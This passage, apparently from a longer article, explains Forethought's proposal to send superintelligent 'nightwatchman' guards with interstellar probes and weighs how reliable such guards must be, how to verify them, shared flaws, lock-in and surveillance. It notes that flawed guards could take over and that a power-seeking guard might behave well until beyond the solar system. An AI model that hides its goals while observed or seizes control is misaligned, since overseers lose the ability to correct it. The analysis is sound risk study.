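A counter is also no use against settlers, who can read the blueprint and build whatever they like when they arrive. In August 2026 Forethought proposed sending a gatekeeper with them, called a nightwatchman after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property. The nightwatchman would be an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

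The idea appeared a few weeks earlier in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario is mostly about events on Earth and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world can prepare. The supplement deals with how people might then share out space, and it mentions a nightwatchman only in passing, as a way to stop colonies from sending probes to seize others' resources. Forethought added the duties of preventing acts that could destroy the universe and preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. It also credits earlier versions of the idea, including a comment by Avi Parrack on the Effective Altruism Forum and discussions at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute.

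The guard has to travel with the probe because distant governments react too slowly. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

Every probe that leaves the solar system has to carry a guard. Forethought would accept delaying the first launches until people have settled the guards' design and rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature, so that the guards can be built to detect the right dangers. It warns against sending the guards later, because a colony that had gone wrong might outrun or overpower them. A replicator front is indeed hard to catch after a late start.

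Forethought adds that the rule is slightly stricter than necessary, since very slow probes and probes that cannot replicate pose no threat. Exempting slow probes looks unsafe unless guards already hold every system within their range. A replicator moving at a thousandth of the speed of light takes 10,000 years to cover 10 light-years, but if it reaches an empty system, it can build a fast launcher.

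**Superiority.** The guard must keep a decisive advantage over everybody else in the colony. It may have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligent AIs, which must either share its goals or be unable to interfere with it. This is demanding because the colony will grow. If the colony's industry doubles every year, the guard's equipment has to double about as often. The guard then expands too, and every hardware extension or software upgrade could introduce a fault.

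No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the guard. The guard also enforces any rules against racing for territory, and it audits computers and other resources for signs of prohibited work. Launches are probably easier to police than payloads. Armstrong and Sandberg's tiny replicator would be easy to hide, but it would need a 35-tonne launch vehicle and a vast launcher, which are much harder to conceal. Forethought thinks the guard might have to watch every large industrial facility in the system.

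The copying rule makes the guards spread at the same rate as the settlers. It also resembles Ellery's tail, because each generation can reproduce only if it passes the limit on. A single missed launch can therefore start a line with no guard, just as a single faulty copy can start a line with no cap. But unlike a counter, a guard can respond to tricks its designers never imagined.

Legitimate authorities can send every guard new rules if everybody votes to ban something or if somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few such discoveries, because science should be nearly complete before people leave for other stars. Having few is better because a warning might take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and anyone who intercepted it would learn about the method.

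Guards could also do optional jobs, such as enforcing contracts between star systems or collecting taxes for shared projects. Without guards, somebody in Andromeda could break an agreement two million years before a partner on Earth found out.

### How reliable the guards must be

Forethought asks for guards that are 100 per cent reliable, but gives a more realistic standard in a footnote: the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be well below one.

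The formula for survivors of a sweep also applies to guards. For the 10¹¹ or so star systems of one galaxy, a 99 per cent chance that no guard fails requires each one's chance of failing during its whole service to be about 10⁻¹³. If the guards serve for 10 billion years, each one's chance of failing has to average about 10⁻²³ per year. For the 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach, assuming each is as large as ours, the requirement becomes 2.5 × 10⁻²³ over the whole service. (These are simple arithmetic and treat failures as independent.)

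No test could show that a guard is this reliable. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one guard in 10¹³ fails, testers would have to watch about 3 × 10¹³ guards for their full service without seeing a failure. Forethought hopes instead for backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. One such proof could cover an unlimited number of copies. But it would not show that the specification is right, that the sensors cannot be fooled, or that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

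Writing the specification may be the hardest part. As a reader's comment on *AI 2040* notes, the supplement says that even torture and slavery are hard to define, and that advanced AI might have to work out the precise boundaries. One question it raises is what exactly counts as a negative experience. "Do not launch a probe without a guard" is much easier to specify, so the nightwatchman looks more promising for containing replicators than for preventing suffering.

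If defence is easier than attack, neighbouring systems would often be unable to repair a failure, and vacuum decay would destroy anything they might have repaired. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a mature civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

### Shared flaws, lock-in and surveillance

A flaw shared by all the guards may be a greater danger than independent failures. If the guards are identical, one undiscovered flaw could affect every colony, and the guards would already have the power to take over. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but admits that more designs raise the chance that at least one is bad.

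Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every guard is flawed. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the colonies, the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6 per cent. Ten designs are therefore better if a flawed guard endangers only its own colony, and much worse if one colony can destroy the rest.

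A third arrangement, which Forethought does not discuss, would put three different guards in every system and let any two overrule the other. If the designs fail independently, the chance that two or more are flawed is only about 0.03 per cent. But the three would have to remain evenly matched as the colony grew, and a fight between superintelligent guards might be as dangerous as the acts they were there to prevent. (These percentages are simple arithmetic for an assumed flaw rate.)

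Forethought also calls its proposal a "lock-in event" because a bad choice might become permanent. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress, but dangerous people will find loopholes in rules that are too narrow and alter ones that are too easy to change. The update channel adds to the risk, since a forged order could reach every guard, and a guard 50,000 light-years away cannot quickly check whether the authority that sent an order is still legitimate. Forethought thinks its plan may be close to the minimum lock-in that avoids catastrophe, because the alternatives it considers would give up freedom or diversity altogether.

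The surveillance would be extensive, but Forethought hopes it can focus on large-scale industry and leave individuals alone, with strict enforcement against causing vacuum decay and much looser enforcement of taxes. Forethought accepts that some people would value the future less under any such system. If the guards switched themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of reach, nobody would then be preventing astronomical suffering.

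It would not trust any present government with these powers. It supports the plan only if a guard can be built that provably enforces the narrow code and nothing else, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees of this kind. Nobody can yet prove that an AI will keep to its remit, let alone one that has to stay ahead of every other intelligence in its system for billions of years.

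A reader of Forethought's post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that, before handing out shares of the reachable universe, people could increase everybody's resources tenfold, see what goes wrong, and repeat this about seven more times inside the solar system. This sensible plan would expose common failures while help was still close. But it could not find failures that occur in only one of 10¹³ guards, and a power-seeking guard might behave well until it had left the solar system.

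### Replicators from somewhere else

The rule covers only probes that leave the solar system after someone begins enforcing it. It does not bind an alien civilisation, whose replicators carry no guard and may already be on their way. It also does not bind a group on Earth that launches a probe earlier or in secret. Every government and private group able to launch a replicating probe would have to accept the rule before the first one left.

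Guards could still help to defend their own systems, since they would already be in place with sensors and weapons. Forethought lists defence against aliens among the shared projects that taxes might pay for. But while designers can make a guard superior to its own colony by giving it a head start and control over what the colony builds, they cannot give it the same advantage over replicators that have developed elsewhere using the resources of other stars.
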